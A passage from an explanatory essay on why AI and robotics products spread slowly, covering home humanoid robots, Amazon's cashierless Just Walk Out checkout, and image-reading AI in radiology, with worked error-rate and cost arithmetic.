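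1X also doesn't appear to have published how much of the work its operators do, but the subscription price limits it. If an operator costs $20 an hour, the $499 monthly fee covers about 25 hours, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left to pay for the robot. If a household needed an hour of help every day, 1X would pay more in wages than it received in fees. Waymo's remote staff cost much less per customer because they give a car occasional advice, whereas a NEO operator has to perform the whole chore.

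NEO is slow even under remote control. In an early press trial, with a person controlling it throughout, it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Poor software alone can't explain that result, so the body, the cameras or the controls must have limited the operator.

### Figure's test in 30 homes

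Figure has published the most informative test so far of a humanoid in unfamiliar homes. In September 2026 it reported that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested its robot there on putting away toys, folding towels and making beds. The robot used the furniture already in each home. Figure had trained the robot's software, Helix 2.5, on each task in other places, with other toys, towels and bedding, and did not adjust it between homes.

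Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that a run counted as a failure if the robot left any part of the task undone or if a person stepped in for safety. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy, or fold each towel within three minutes so that its corners nearly met. To make a bed, it had to pull the pillows and both corners of the duvet up to the top third and leave the cover smooth.

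Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. Because the scoring was all-or-nothing, this figure understates how well the robot handled each object. A robot that puts away each toy 96% of the time will clear all 14 only about 56% of the time, assuming the toys are independent. But by the same arithmetic, it would have to put away each toy more than 99.9% of the time to clear the room 99% of the time.

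Figure also compared two versions of the software that differed only in whether they had trained on Index before learning the three chores. Index is a huge collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks, filmed with phones and wearable cameras, and it grows by some 50,000 hours a day. The version that learned the chores from scratch succeeded only about 8% of the time. The comparison is good evidence that watching people helps a robot in unfamiliar homes.

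Figure's test is much weaker evidence that a product is near. The company chose the tasks, brought the objects and scored the results, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed them. A robot on sale would also have to work around children, pets and stairs. Still, the test is considerably better than a staged video. Brooks had written a few weeks earlier that humanoid demonstrations took place in "homes" that were film sets with wide, clear walkways, and that no laboratory had shown a robot that could get around almost any American home. A test in 30 rented homes doesn't meet that standard, but it is a serious attempt to do so.

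### Whether video can teach dexterity

A robot that can find its way around any home may still handle dishes clumsily. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that companies such as Figure and Tesla cannot fix this by training on more video, because human dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't record.

These companies hope to repeat the success of software that learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from enormous amounts of data. He argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has a comparably good way to record, store and play back what a hand feels, so there is no large collection of touch data to learn from.

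Brooks then describes an experiment from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. She fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long when her fingertips were numbed. Each fingertip has about 1,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, and others in the hand detect stretching or the vibrations of an object starting to slip. A video of her hand would show how her fingers moved but not how hard they pressed.

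The experiment supports Brooks less than he suggests. The woman lit the match without feeling in her fingertips, and taking four times as long might be acceptable for a home robot that has all day to work. The Roomba succeeded that way, by doing a slow job often. However, unlike a robot trained on video, the woman could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm and had years of practice with working fingertips.

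Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for many kinds of robot. Its *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that folded T-shirts using two industrial arms with simple two-fingered grippers, although it had never trained on folding with those arms. The model succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. That matched skilled human operators trying the same arms for the first time. The result shows that a robot can fold clothes fairly well without anything like a human sense of touch.

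But folding is one of the tasks the two sides disagree about least. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who wrote that folding towels and T-shirts requires little force, no feeling in the fingers and a precision of only one to three centimetres. Figure's test allowed a gap of about an inch between the corners of a folded towel, which is within that range. Handling toys and duvets also requires little precision or sense of touch. Figure's results are evidence against the view that robots trained on human video can't work in new homes, but they hardly test the claim about touch.

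Holson proposed harder tasks for a "robot Olympics", such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. In December 2025, in a post whose title mentions a robot Olympics, Physical Intelligence said it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks. It gave its model extra training for these tasks. The result is evidence against a strong version of Brooks's argument, that today's robots can't do such tasks, but a family can't retrain its robot for every new chore.

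Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on loading a sweet potato into an air fryer without extra training. The robot made a few false starts and did only part of the job, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company searched the training data and found only two recordings from its own robots that involved an air fryer, both of a robot closing one, along with some from a public collection. The model had apparently combined these with knowledge from elsewhere, which a general home robot would have to do all the time.

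An earlier experiment with π0.5, Physical Intelligence's 2025 model for unfamiliar homes, helps explain why the Roomba's sales were of so little use. With all its training data, the model scored 83% on familiar kinds of household tasks, with credit for partly finished ones. When the company left out data from robot arms it had placed in many other homes, that score fell to 57%, and the share of instructions the robot followed on tests unlike the training data fell from 94% to 33%. The tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners that had been in homes for years could not have supplied the missing data, which came from arms handling objects.

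Robot makers are starting to add touch. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that the hands 1X showed for NEO in July 2026 can sense contact and control their force. A group at MIT has attached a touch-sensing robot hand to a glove, so that a person can move the robot's fingers and record what they touch. If large amounts of this data make robots much better at delicate jobs, Brooks will have been right that touch data was missing but too pessimistic about how soon anyone would collect it.

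Brooks expects progress to be slow in any case. His rule of thumb is that a robot needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine of reliability. The Roomba's history roughly fits this rule. In 1989, thirteen years before the Roomba went on sale, Jones showed an ancestor of it picking up pretend dirt, and found that it wasn't sturdy enough to clean his apartment. By the same rule, a robot that makes beds in strangers' homes in 2026 would be dependable in the late 2030s at the earliest.

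That rule comes from one engineer's experience of machines that people mostly programmed by hand. Figure improved its robot's success rate by adding data, which may take less time. The company also used small training runs to forecast a larger run's error in predicting actions, measured on data held back from training. But it has not published a similar forecast of how many beds the robot will make properly, which a buyer would need.

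## Checkout without cashiers, from small shops to supermarkets

Figure's robot failed its test if it left a single toy on the floor. A shop receipt has to meet a similar standard, because one wrong line makes the total wrong. Amazon's Just Walk Out system produces receipts without a cashier. Customers take what they want and leave, and the system charges them for it. Amazon built it for small shops, extended it to full-size supermarkets in 2021 and began removing it from those stores in 2024. It still sells the system to stadiums, hospitals and universities.

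### How the system charges a shopper

Customers usually tap a card at an entry gate. The system links the card to a temporary number, which identifies that shopper until they leave. Ceiling cameras follow the shopper, and weight sensors in the shelves help with items small enough for a hand to hide. Amazon's *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?* adds that the system has a three-dimensional map of the shop and a catalogue of its products. When someone reaches into a shelf, the software has to determine who it was, what they took and how many. If the shopper puts an item back, even on the wrong shelf, the software should remove it from the bill.

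All of these steps can go wrong. *Grab* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar system, built independently and tried in a shop. Different products can come in nearly identical packets or weigh the same, and one customer can block the camera's view of another. In the trial, nearly 40% of the shoppers' actions were deliberate attempts to confuse the system. About 93% of the items it recorded were correct, and it recorded about 91% of the items it should have. Ordinary shoppers would be easier to follow, but a shop could hardly bill people at that accuracy.

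In an interview for *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024), Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice president who helped invent the system, said the software estimates how likely it is to be right about what each shopper took. If that estimate falls below a threshold, a person may check the video before Amazon issues the receipt. Staff also check a sample of borderline cases and label videos to train the software.

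### Into the supermarket and out again

Amazon opened its first Go shop to the public in Seattle in 2018 and its first Fresh supermarket in 2020, according to Associated Press' *Amazon to close Amazon Go, Amazon Fresh locations* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Amazon opens its first full-sized grocery store with cashierless checkout technology* (2021) reports that most Go shops had 1,200 to 2,300 square feet of space. Amazon's cashierless checkout system, Just Walk Out, did not reach a Fresh supermarket until June 2021. That store, in Bellevue, Washington, was the fourteenth in the chain and covered 25,000 square feet, according to Supermarket News' *Amazon brings ‘Just Walk Out’ technology to Amazon Fresh* (2021). Customers there could still use an ordinary checkout.

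In April 2024 Amazon announced that it would remove Just Walk Out from the 28 Fresh and two Whole Foods supermarkets in the United States that used it. It chose instead the Dash Cart, a trolley with a scanner and a screen. Kumar told Del Rey that people on a large shopping trip want to see what they are spending, find products and check that their coupons have worked. Amazon was also rearranging the Fresh stores, and a spokesman said that changing the layout or the range of products would require significant retraining of the system.

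On 27 January 2026, Amazon said it would close both chains, which then had 15 Go and 57 Fresh stores, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon said it had not yet found "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion".

The Fresh closures are poor evidence about Just Walk Out, because Amazon had decided nearly two years earlier to remove it from those stores. The Go closures are better evidence, because those small shops were designed around the system and Amazon still did not want to expand the business. But a chain of shops can also fail because of its rents, prices or locations, and Amazon did not say how much each of these mattered.

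### Why large baskets are harder

Suppose that the system misreads each item 2% of the time and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in a basket of *n* items is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

If a system has an independent 2% chance of misreading each item, the chance of at least one error is about 10% for 5 items and 64% for 50. In the year to January 2026, customers using Amazon's cashierless checkout outside its own shops took 36.7 million items in 17.7 million visits, according to Amazon. That is about two items a visit, which gives a 4% chance of an error. To reach 4% for a 50-item basket, engineers would have to cut misreadings by a factor of 25, to about one item in 1,200. A system that is accurate enough for a snack bar can therefore be far from accurate enough for a supermarket.

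Errors also accumulate as the system processes a single item. According to Amazon's *Enhancing Just Walk Out technology with multi-modal AI* (2024), earlier versions of Just Walk Out used separate steps to detect that a shopper had touched something, track the item, identify it and count how many the shopper had taken. If each step is right 99.5% of the time, all four are right only about 98% of the time. Errors compound in the same way when AI models carry out long tasks.

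In July 2024 Amazon announced a single model that analyses all the sensor data together. Amazon said the model was more accurate than the previous version and worked better in unfamiliar shops, but it does not appear to have published error rates for either.

In a real shop the errors are not independent. GeekWire reports that Amazon demonstrated the new model on a refrigerator whose glass door had fogged up. Such a door could hide every item a shopper takes from behind it. Suppose the average error rate is still 2%, but all the errors fall in one visit in ten, when the system misreads a fifth of the items. Then only about 10% of 50-item baskets contain an error, instead of 64%, though each of those baskets has about ten errors. Clustering therefore makes large baskets less of a problem than the simple formula suggests.

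Other errors become more likely in a large shop. A shopper who stays half an hour passes many more people than one who stays a minute, so the system has more chances to confuse two customers. One such mistake could put everything the two pick up afterwards on the wrong bills. Groups are a problem even in small shops. A hotel shop in Kalamazoo, Michigan, charges everyone who enters together to one card, according to WKFR's *Walk In And Walk Out At New Cashierless Store In Kalamazoo*. That is more reasonable for a couple buying drinks than for two neighbours doing their weekly shopping.

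### The dispute over human review

In May 2023 the news site The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India had worked on Just Walk Out as of mid-2022. Their jobs included labelling images and videos and double-checking some transactions, according to The Information's *What’s Behind Headlines About Amazon’s 'Just Walk Out' Feature*. Amazon disputed the number of staff but acknowledged both kinds of work. In its original report, The Information also claimed that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*.

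The story attracted little attention until April 2024, when a version spread widely online and gave many people the impression that workers in India had been watching shoppers live and adding up their bills. Amazon denied this and said its software produced the receipts automatically. Jon Jenkins, who ran Just Walk Out, said in Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out* that claims of heavy human intervention had "no factual basis".

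Kumar gave Del Rey a less absolute answer. He said that 700 "sounds high", but that staff had labelled a significant portion of the early transactions in large shops. They did this to train the software, he said, not while it was producing the receipts. He said people now reviewed only a small share of receipts, but he would not give the figure.

By Amazon's own account, its first large shops needed a great deal of human labelling. It is not known how many of the reported 700 reviews were checks that a receipt depended on. Labelling for training is an investment, and Amazon can do less of it as the software improves. Checking receipts, which shoppers never see, is part of the unit cost of every basket, much as remote assistance is part of the unit cost of a driverless taxi ride.

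The reported rate is at least plausible for large baskets. If 2.4% of items were doubtful and the system sent any basket containing one to a person, it would send about 70% of 50-item baskets but only 4.7% of two-item baskets, which is within the reported target. The same software could therefore meet the target in a small shop and miss it badly in a supermarket. This doesn't confirm the reported rate, because the average basket in 2022 was probably much smaller than 50 items.

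### What each way of paying costs

Amazon does not appear to have published the cost of equipping a shop or reviewing a receipt, so this comparison uses invented figures except where noted. The small shop has 1,500 square feet and 50,000 customers a year, roughly the average for Just Walk Out sites outside Amazon, and each customer buys two items. The supermarket has 25,000 square feet and 500,000 customers a year, who each buy 50 items.

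Staff cost $20 an hour. (Amazon advertised starting pay of $16.90, plus benefits, at the Bellevue store in 2021.) The other assumptions are:

- A cashier spends a minute on each customer and three seconds on each item.
- One attendant watches six self-checkout machines. A customer needs one minute for two items and six minutes for 50, and the machine costs 10 cents per customer.
- A smart cart costs $5,000, lasts five years and makes ten trips a day.
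- Cameras and sensors cost $60 per square foot and last five years.
- The system sends 2% of items to a person, who spends a minute on each.

| Cost per customer | Small shop, 2 items | Supermarket, 50 items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cashier | $0.37 | $1.17 |
| Self-checkout | $0.16 | $0.43 |
| Smart cart | not needed | $0.27 |
| Just Walk Out, equipment | $0.36 | $0.60 |
| Just Walk Out, human review | $0.01 | $0.33 |
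| **Just Walk Out, total** | **$0.37** | **$0.93** |

On these assumptions, Just Walk Out costs the supermarket less than a cashier but more than twice as much as self-checkout. The relevant comparison for a supermarket is with the simpler systems it could install, not with cashiers. Kumar accepted that carts would always cost less than Just Walk Out, because a shop needs carts in proportion to its shoppers but cameras in proportion to its floor area. A supermarket can also buy twenty carts and see whether people use them, as Staples did with its first warehouse robots, but cameras have to cover every aisle that shoppers may use.

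The result depends heavily on the cost of review. If reviewers earned $5 an hour, the supermarket's total would fall to about 68 cents. If the equipment also cost half as much, the total would fall to 38 cents, slightly below self-checkout. Such a drop in equipment cost is plausible, since Amazon says it has cut deployment costs by more than half since 2018. But if a reviewer earning $20 an hour had to go through a whole basket at ten seconds an item, each reviewed basket would cost $2.78, more than twice as much as a cashier. The cost of review therefore depends greatly on whether the software can identify which item is in doubt.

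Theft could change the ranking too. Liu and colleagues note that self-checkout can increase shoplifting. If the extra theft came to half a percent of a $150 basket, the added 75 cents would make self-checkout cost about as much as a cashier.

Carts and self-checkout also need no separate step to catch errors, because customers see each item appear on a screen and can object if it is wrong. A Just Walk Out customer in a supermarket would have to check a 50-line receipt at home. Amazon reported that 98% of Dash Cart users were satisfied, though people who dislike such carts presumably don't use them. The Fresh stores failed even with the carts.

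### Where the system still sells

In April 2024 the system was in about 140 locations outside Amazon's own shops. By January 2026 it was in more than 360, in five countries, and more than 40 Amazon warehouses used it in their breakrooms. Amazon's undated product page lists more than 375 outside locations. In September 2026, a company that installs the system for Amazon, 365 Retail Markets (2026), announced a new shop at a technical college in Washington state.

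In the small shop in the example, Just Walk Out costs the same as a cashier and more than self-checkout, so saving labour at the till can't be the main attraction. Stadiums buy the system because queues lose them sales. Thousands of people want a drink during the same short break, and many give up if the line is long. If each extra customer brings in $3 of profit, the shop in the example needs 12% more customers to pay for its equipment. Amazon, the seller, says that Delaware North, which runs food stands at stadiums, serves 20–30% more customers in its Just Walk Out shops than at traditional stands. Some of those extra customers may come from other stands in the same building, although Kumar says they don't.

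Hospitals and campuses often have the opposite problem, because so few people come at night that a cashier would be idle for most of the shift. Staffing a till for ten hours a night at $20 an hour costs $73,000 a year, four times the yearly cost of the equipment in the example. In both kinds of place, customers don't arrive in numbers that suit a cashier's shift. Supermarkets have busy periods too, but they can open more tills and spread the cost of each cashier over a long day of steady trade.

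The sites are also small and tend to earn a lot per square foot, the measure Forrester says Amazon looks at. Most of what they sell comes in rigid packets. The cameras have trouble with clothes, which fold and stretch, so Amazon uses radio tags that a gate can read for stadium merchandise. Tagging prepares the product for the machine, as Kiva prepared the warehouse floor. A tag is affordable on a team shirt but might cost too much on a tin of soup, and the metal in the tin interferes with the signal.

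An analyst at Javelin Strategy & Research told PaymentsJournal that the closed shops failed for commercial rather than technical reasons. That is broadly right, but the two are hard to separate in a supermarket, where more accurate software would also cost less to run because it would need less human review. Just Walk Out saturated prematurely in supermarkets. Amazon expected it to serve large shops, tried it in about 30 and withdrew. It has found a niche in small shops with awkward demand, and that niche was still growing in 2026.

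The niche is small compared with the market Amazon hoped for. All the outside sites together sold fewer than 37 million items in a year, about as many as one and a half of the example supermarkets. Amazon said in 2024 that it was still developing the system for large shops. If it tries supermarkets again, it will have to persuade them to pay for cameras over every aisle when a cart already lets customers skip the queue.

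## Image-reading AI in radiology

Unlike supermarkets, which had cheaper ways to do without cashiers, hospitals had no cheap substitute for radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. He compared the radiologist to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down (Fortune, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers no objection from the other two AI researchers on stage.

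The forecast was plausible at the time. Neural networks had recently become good at recognising objects in photographs, and hospitals had years of digital scans that a program could learn from. A year later, CheXNet, a program trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, did better than the average of four radiologists at deciding whether an X-ray showed pneumonia. But the test covered only one condition and one kind of image, and the radiologists worked without the patient's history, which they would normally consult.

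### More products and more radiologists

By the end of March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,524 medical devices that use AI, and 1,164 of them were for radiology, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. IntuitionLabs, working from the FDA's list, counts 335 authorisations of such devices across all of medicine in 2025, up from 235 in 2024.

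FDA clearance is weak evidence that a product helps patients. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of 1,430 devices came through the streamlined 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is roughly equivalent to one already on sale. An MIT team found registered prospective trials for only 0.3% of the cleared radiology tools, about three products, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

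Many radiologists don't use these products. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun testing or deploying it reported a high degree of success.

Radiologists have become scarcer and better paid. The United States had about 37,500 practising radiologists in 2025, and roughly half of all job openings went unfilled in 2023, according to WFTV's *Are radiologists in demand?*. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Average pay that year was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, according to Mousa, though inflation accounts for most of the rise. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Government forecasters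 expect employment in radiology to grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

These figures rule out mass replacement so far, but AI may still have saved some work. The shortage might have been worse without it.

### One finding at a time

Most radiology AI products detect one kind of abnormality in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT scan. According to Mousa, about 60% of the products target stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans at American hospitals. A radiologist who examines a chest scan after a car crash has to notice any broken rib, collapsed lung or unsuspected tumour. A tool that detects only broken ribs leaves the radiologist to look for everything else.

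A tool can create work even in the part of the job it does. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding, and that a tool catches 90% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans. It raises 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so nearly three in four are false. The tool may still be worth having, because a radiologist who reads the 67 flagged scans first will reach most of the bleeding patients sooner. But a hospital that ran 20 such tools on every scan would get about one false alert per scan. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because somebody has to sort the true detections from the false.

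### Accuracy at other hospitals

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues tested whether a program that detected pneumonia at some hospitals would also work at another. They used about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American institutions and measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A program trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

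The program had probably learned to use the hospital an X-ray came from as a clue to pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed the disease, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and a network could identify which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would have scored 0.861, but this shortcut did not help with X-rays from Indiana.

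More recent products have the same weakness. According to Mousa, a tool's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Of the 2024 products whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. A maker can retrain its model for a new hospital, but in the United States the retrained model needs new approval.

A good average score can also hide complete failure on one disease. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five openly available models that accept both images and text on 6,048 questions about chest X-rays. Two of the models missed all 432 collapsed lungs, while two others caught 38% and 67% of them. The first two wrote fluent explanations that named the signs of a collapsed lung but said they were absent. Yet their internal activity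 contained the information needed, since a simple classifier could detect the collapsed lungs from it. An emergency department that chose a model by its average score could easily pick one of these two.

### A doctor and a program together

Having a doctor check the program's answer is a less effective safeguard against errors than one might expect. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI prediction. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but showing them its prediction did not improve their diagnoses on average. Confident predictions helped, while uncertain ones made the diagnoses worse.

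Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated them as an independent opinion even though both were based on the same image. Suppose that one patient in ten has pneumonia and that a faint shadow multiplies the odds by four. If the doctor and the AI each noticed a different sign of that strength, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 16:9, a 64% chance of pneumonia. If both noticed the same shadow, the odds should rise only to 4:9, a 31% chance, but a doctor who counted the shadow twice would still estimate 64%.

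Some doctors trust the program too much. Mousa describes a 2004 study in which 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms (breast X-rays) with computer prompts and found barely half of the cancers. Another group read the same films without prompts and found 68%. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, probably because doctors were reassured when no prompt appeared.

Controlled trials of early mammogram-reading software were encouraging, and from 2001 the public insurer Medicare paid American clinics $7 extra for each mammogram read with it. By 2010 doctors used it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But when researchers compared clinics with and without the software, they found that it led to 20% more biopsies and no more cancers detected. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. A product can spread through most of its first market because an insurer pays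 for it, so high sales are poor evidence that it works.

### Payment and liability

The FDA has a higher standard for software that works without a doctor. The maker must show that the software rejects images it cannot read reliably, such as blurred ones. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few products to have met this standard. It can be used only for adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, and if the photographs are poor, it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. Like a Level 4 taxi, it works without supervision only within a limited operating domain.

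Malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover such software. According to Mousa, their contracts now often exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, because one fault could harm many patients at once. Carmakers face the same problem with self-driving cars. The maker of IDx-DR deals with it by accepting liability itself when clinics follow the instructions.

Some hospital managers think these rules are now the main obstacle. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* reports that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has claimed AI could already replace a great many radiologists. He may be right about some narrow tasks, but with so few prospective trials, a hospital would have little evidence about which readings it could safely leave to software.

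### Tasks and jobs

Hinton's forecast covered only one part of a radiologist's job, reading images, but his advice was about the whole job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, cited by Mousa, staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors, taught and checked which scans patients needed. If AI halved the reading time, it would free 18% of the working day. The same staff could handle about 22% more patients (1/0.82 ≈ 1.22), assuming their other work grows in line with the number of patients. Even if AI made reading instant, they could handle only 56% more.

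The study is old, and some radiologists now work from home and do little but read images. If AI halved reading time, a radiologist who reads for 90% of the day would save 45% of the day and could handle about 82% more patients. AI therefore threatens these jobs much more than those of radiologists who work in hospitals.

Faster reading can also raise demand for scans. If 100 radiologists can each handle 22% more patients and demand grows by 22%, a hospital still needs all 100. Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008. Doctors order more scans when results come back quickly, and whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common. But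 scanners also became faster in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from faster reading.

Meeting growing demand for scans takes technologists, who operate the scanners, as well as radiologists. The San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 technologists, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026). Faster reading can't increase the number of scans where nobody is available to take them.

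### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' workload comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

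*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

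| Result | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

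In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and screening found 29% more cancers. The difference in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, could be due to chance. The trial's preset criterion for accepting the AI method was ruling out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The results met it, ruling out an increase of more than 18%.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but by the rates in the table, that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found within two years. Finding them early may save lives, and many were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and the trial has not run long enough to show how many.

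How much work AI saves depends on how many radiologists read each mammogram. Nearly all the readings saved in the Swedish MASAI trial were second readings, and a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Germany's programme also requires two readers, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, so AI could save work there in the same way. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the rule used in MASAI would save nothing. To save readings there, the software would have to replace the only reader, and it would be much harder to persuade regulators and insurers to accept that.

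The trial also used an older version of Transpara, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers, so better use of the scores might catch some of these earlier.

### General models and whole scans

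A model that could answer any question about any scan would not be limited to one finding. General models came close on easy questions in 2025. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for Zero-Shot Multimodal Medical Reasoning in Radiology and Radiation Oncology* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered about 95% of the X-ray questions it was given and about 85% of the MRI and CT questions.

The same model did far worse on hard cases. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 images, each with a single definite diagnosis that an experienced radiologist should be able to recognise. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best of five models, 30%. Three months later Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%, as the team reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

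A second version of the test, in 2026, had 200 cases and also measured whether models abstained when they were likely to be wrong. A confident correct answer earned 10 points, a confident wrong answer lost 10, and "I don't know" scored zero. A model that answered every case confidently and got 60% right would score 400 out of 2,000. A model that confidently answered only half the cases and got 90% of those right would score 800, despite making 90 correct diagnoses instead of 120. The best models had almost caught up with radiologists on accuracy, but they still scored lower. Radiologists scored 989, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

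The cases in these tests are harder than most in ordinary work, but the tests are easier in another way because every image contains something to find. Many real scans are normal, and a false alarm has consequences.

Specialised models that draft a report on the whole scan are closer to a product. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes a study of 237,905 past scans and 50 conditions. The company's models identified about 40% more confirmed findings than the original reports, and radiologists who used them worked 27% faster on CT and 31% faster on X-rays. The company ran the study itself, and the 40% figure does not account for findings the models missed. Harrison.ai claims that its model passed part of the examination that qualifies British radiologists, with a median score of 86.5 against a pass mark of 73.2.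 The model passed only 24% of the papers on an older part of the same examination, according to *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5* (2026).

The one-finding limit is therefore weakening, at least in research. Mosaic's models were still awaiting FDA authorisation in November 2026, and both companies expect a radiologist to review and sign each report. New radiology AI products keep arriving, so the field has not stalled as Level 3 driving did. But most still serve the first market, helping a doctor with one finding, and no product appears to have American clearance to read whole scans alone.

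### Hinton's later view

In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, with AI making the radiologists more efficient and accurate.

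The narrower forecast was also wrong about the timing. Ten years after the remark, radiologists still did better on hard cases, though their accuracy was only slightly higher. The MASAI trial supports his newer view, at least for breast screening in countries where two readers check each mammogram.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists, which would have done more damage. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so those who started between 2016 and 2021 are now qualified. Each year's class has a little over 1,000 people, so if training had stopped in 2016, the country would now have more than 5,000 fewer radiologists, or about one in seven of those in practice.

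## Machine translation from 1954 to today

In January 1954, just after watching a computer in New York translate Russian sentences into English, the linguist Leon Dostert predicted that such translation might well be an accomplished fact in important fields "five, perhaps three years hence". His forecast was even shorter than the five to ten years Hinton gave AI to overtake radiologists at reading images, but machine translation took about half a century and a different method to reach that point.

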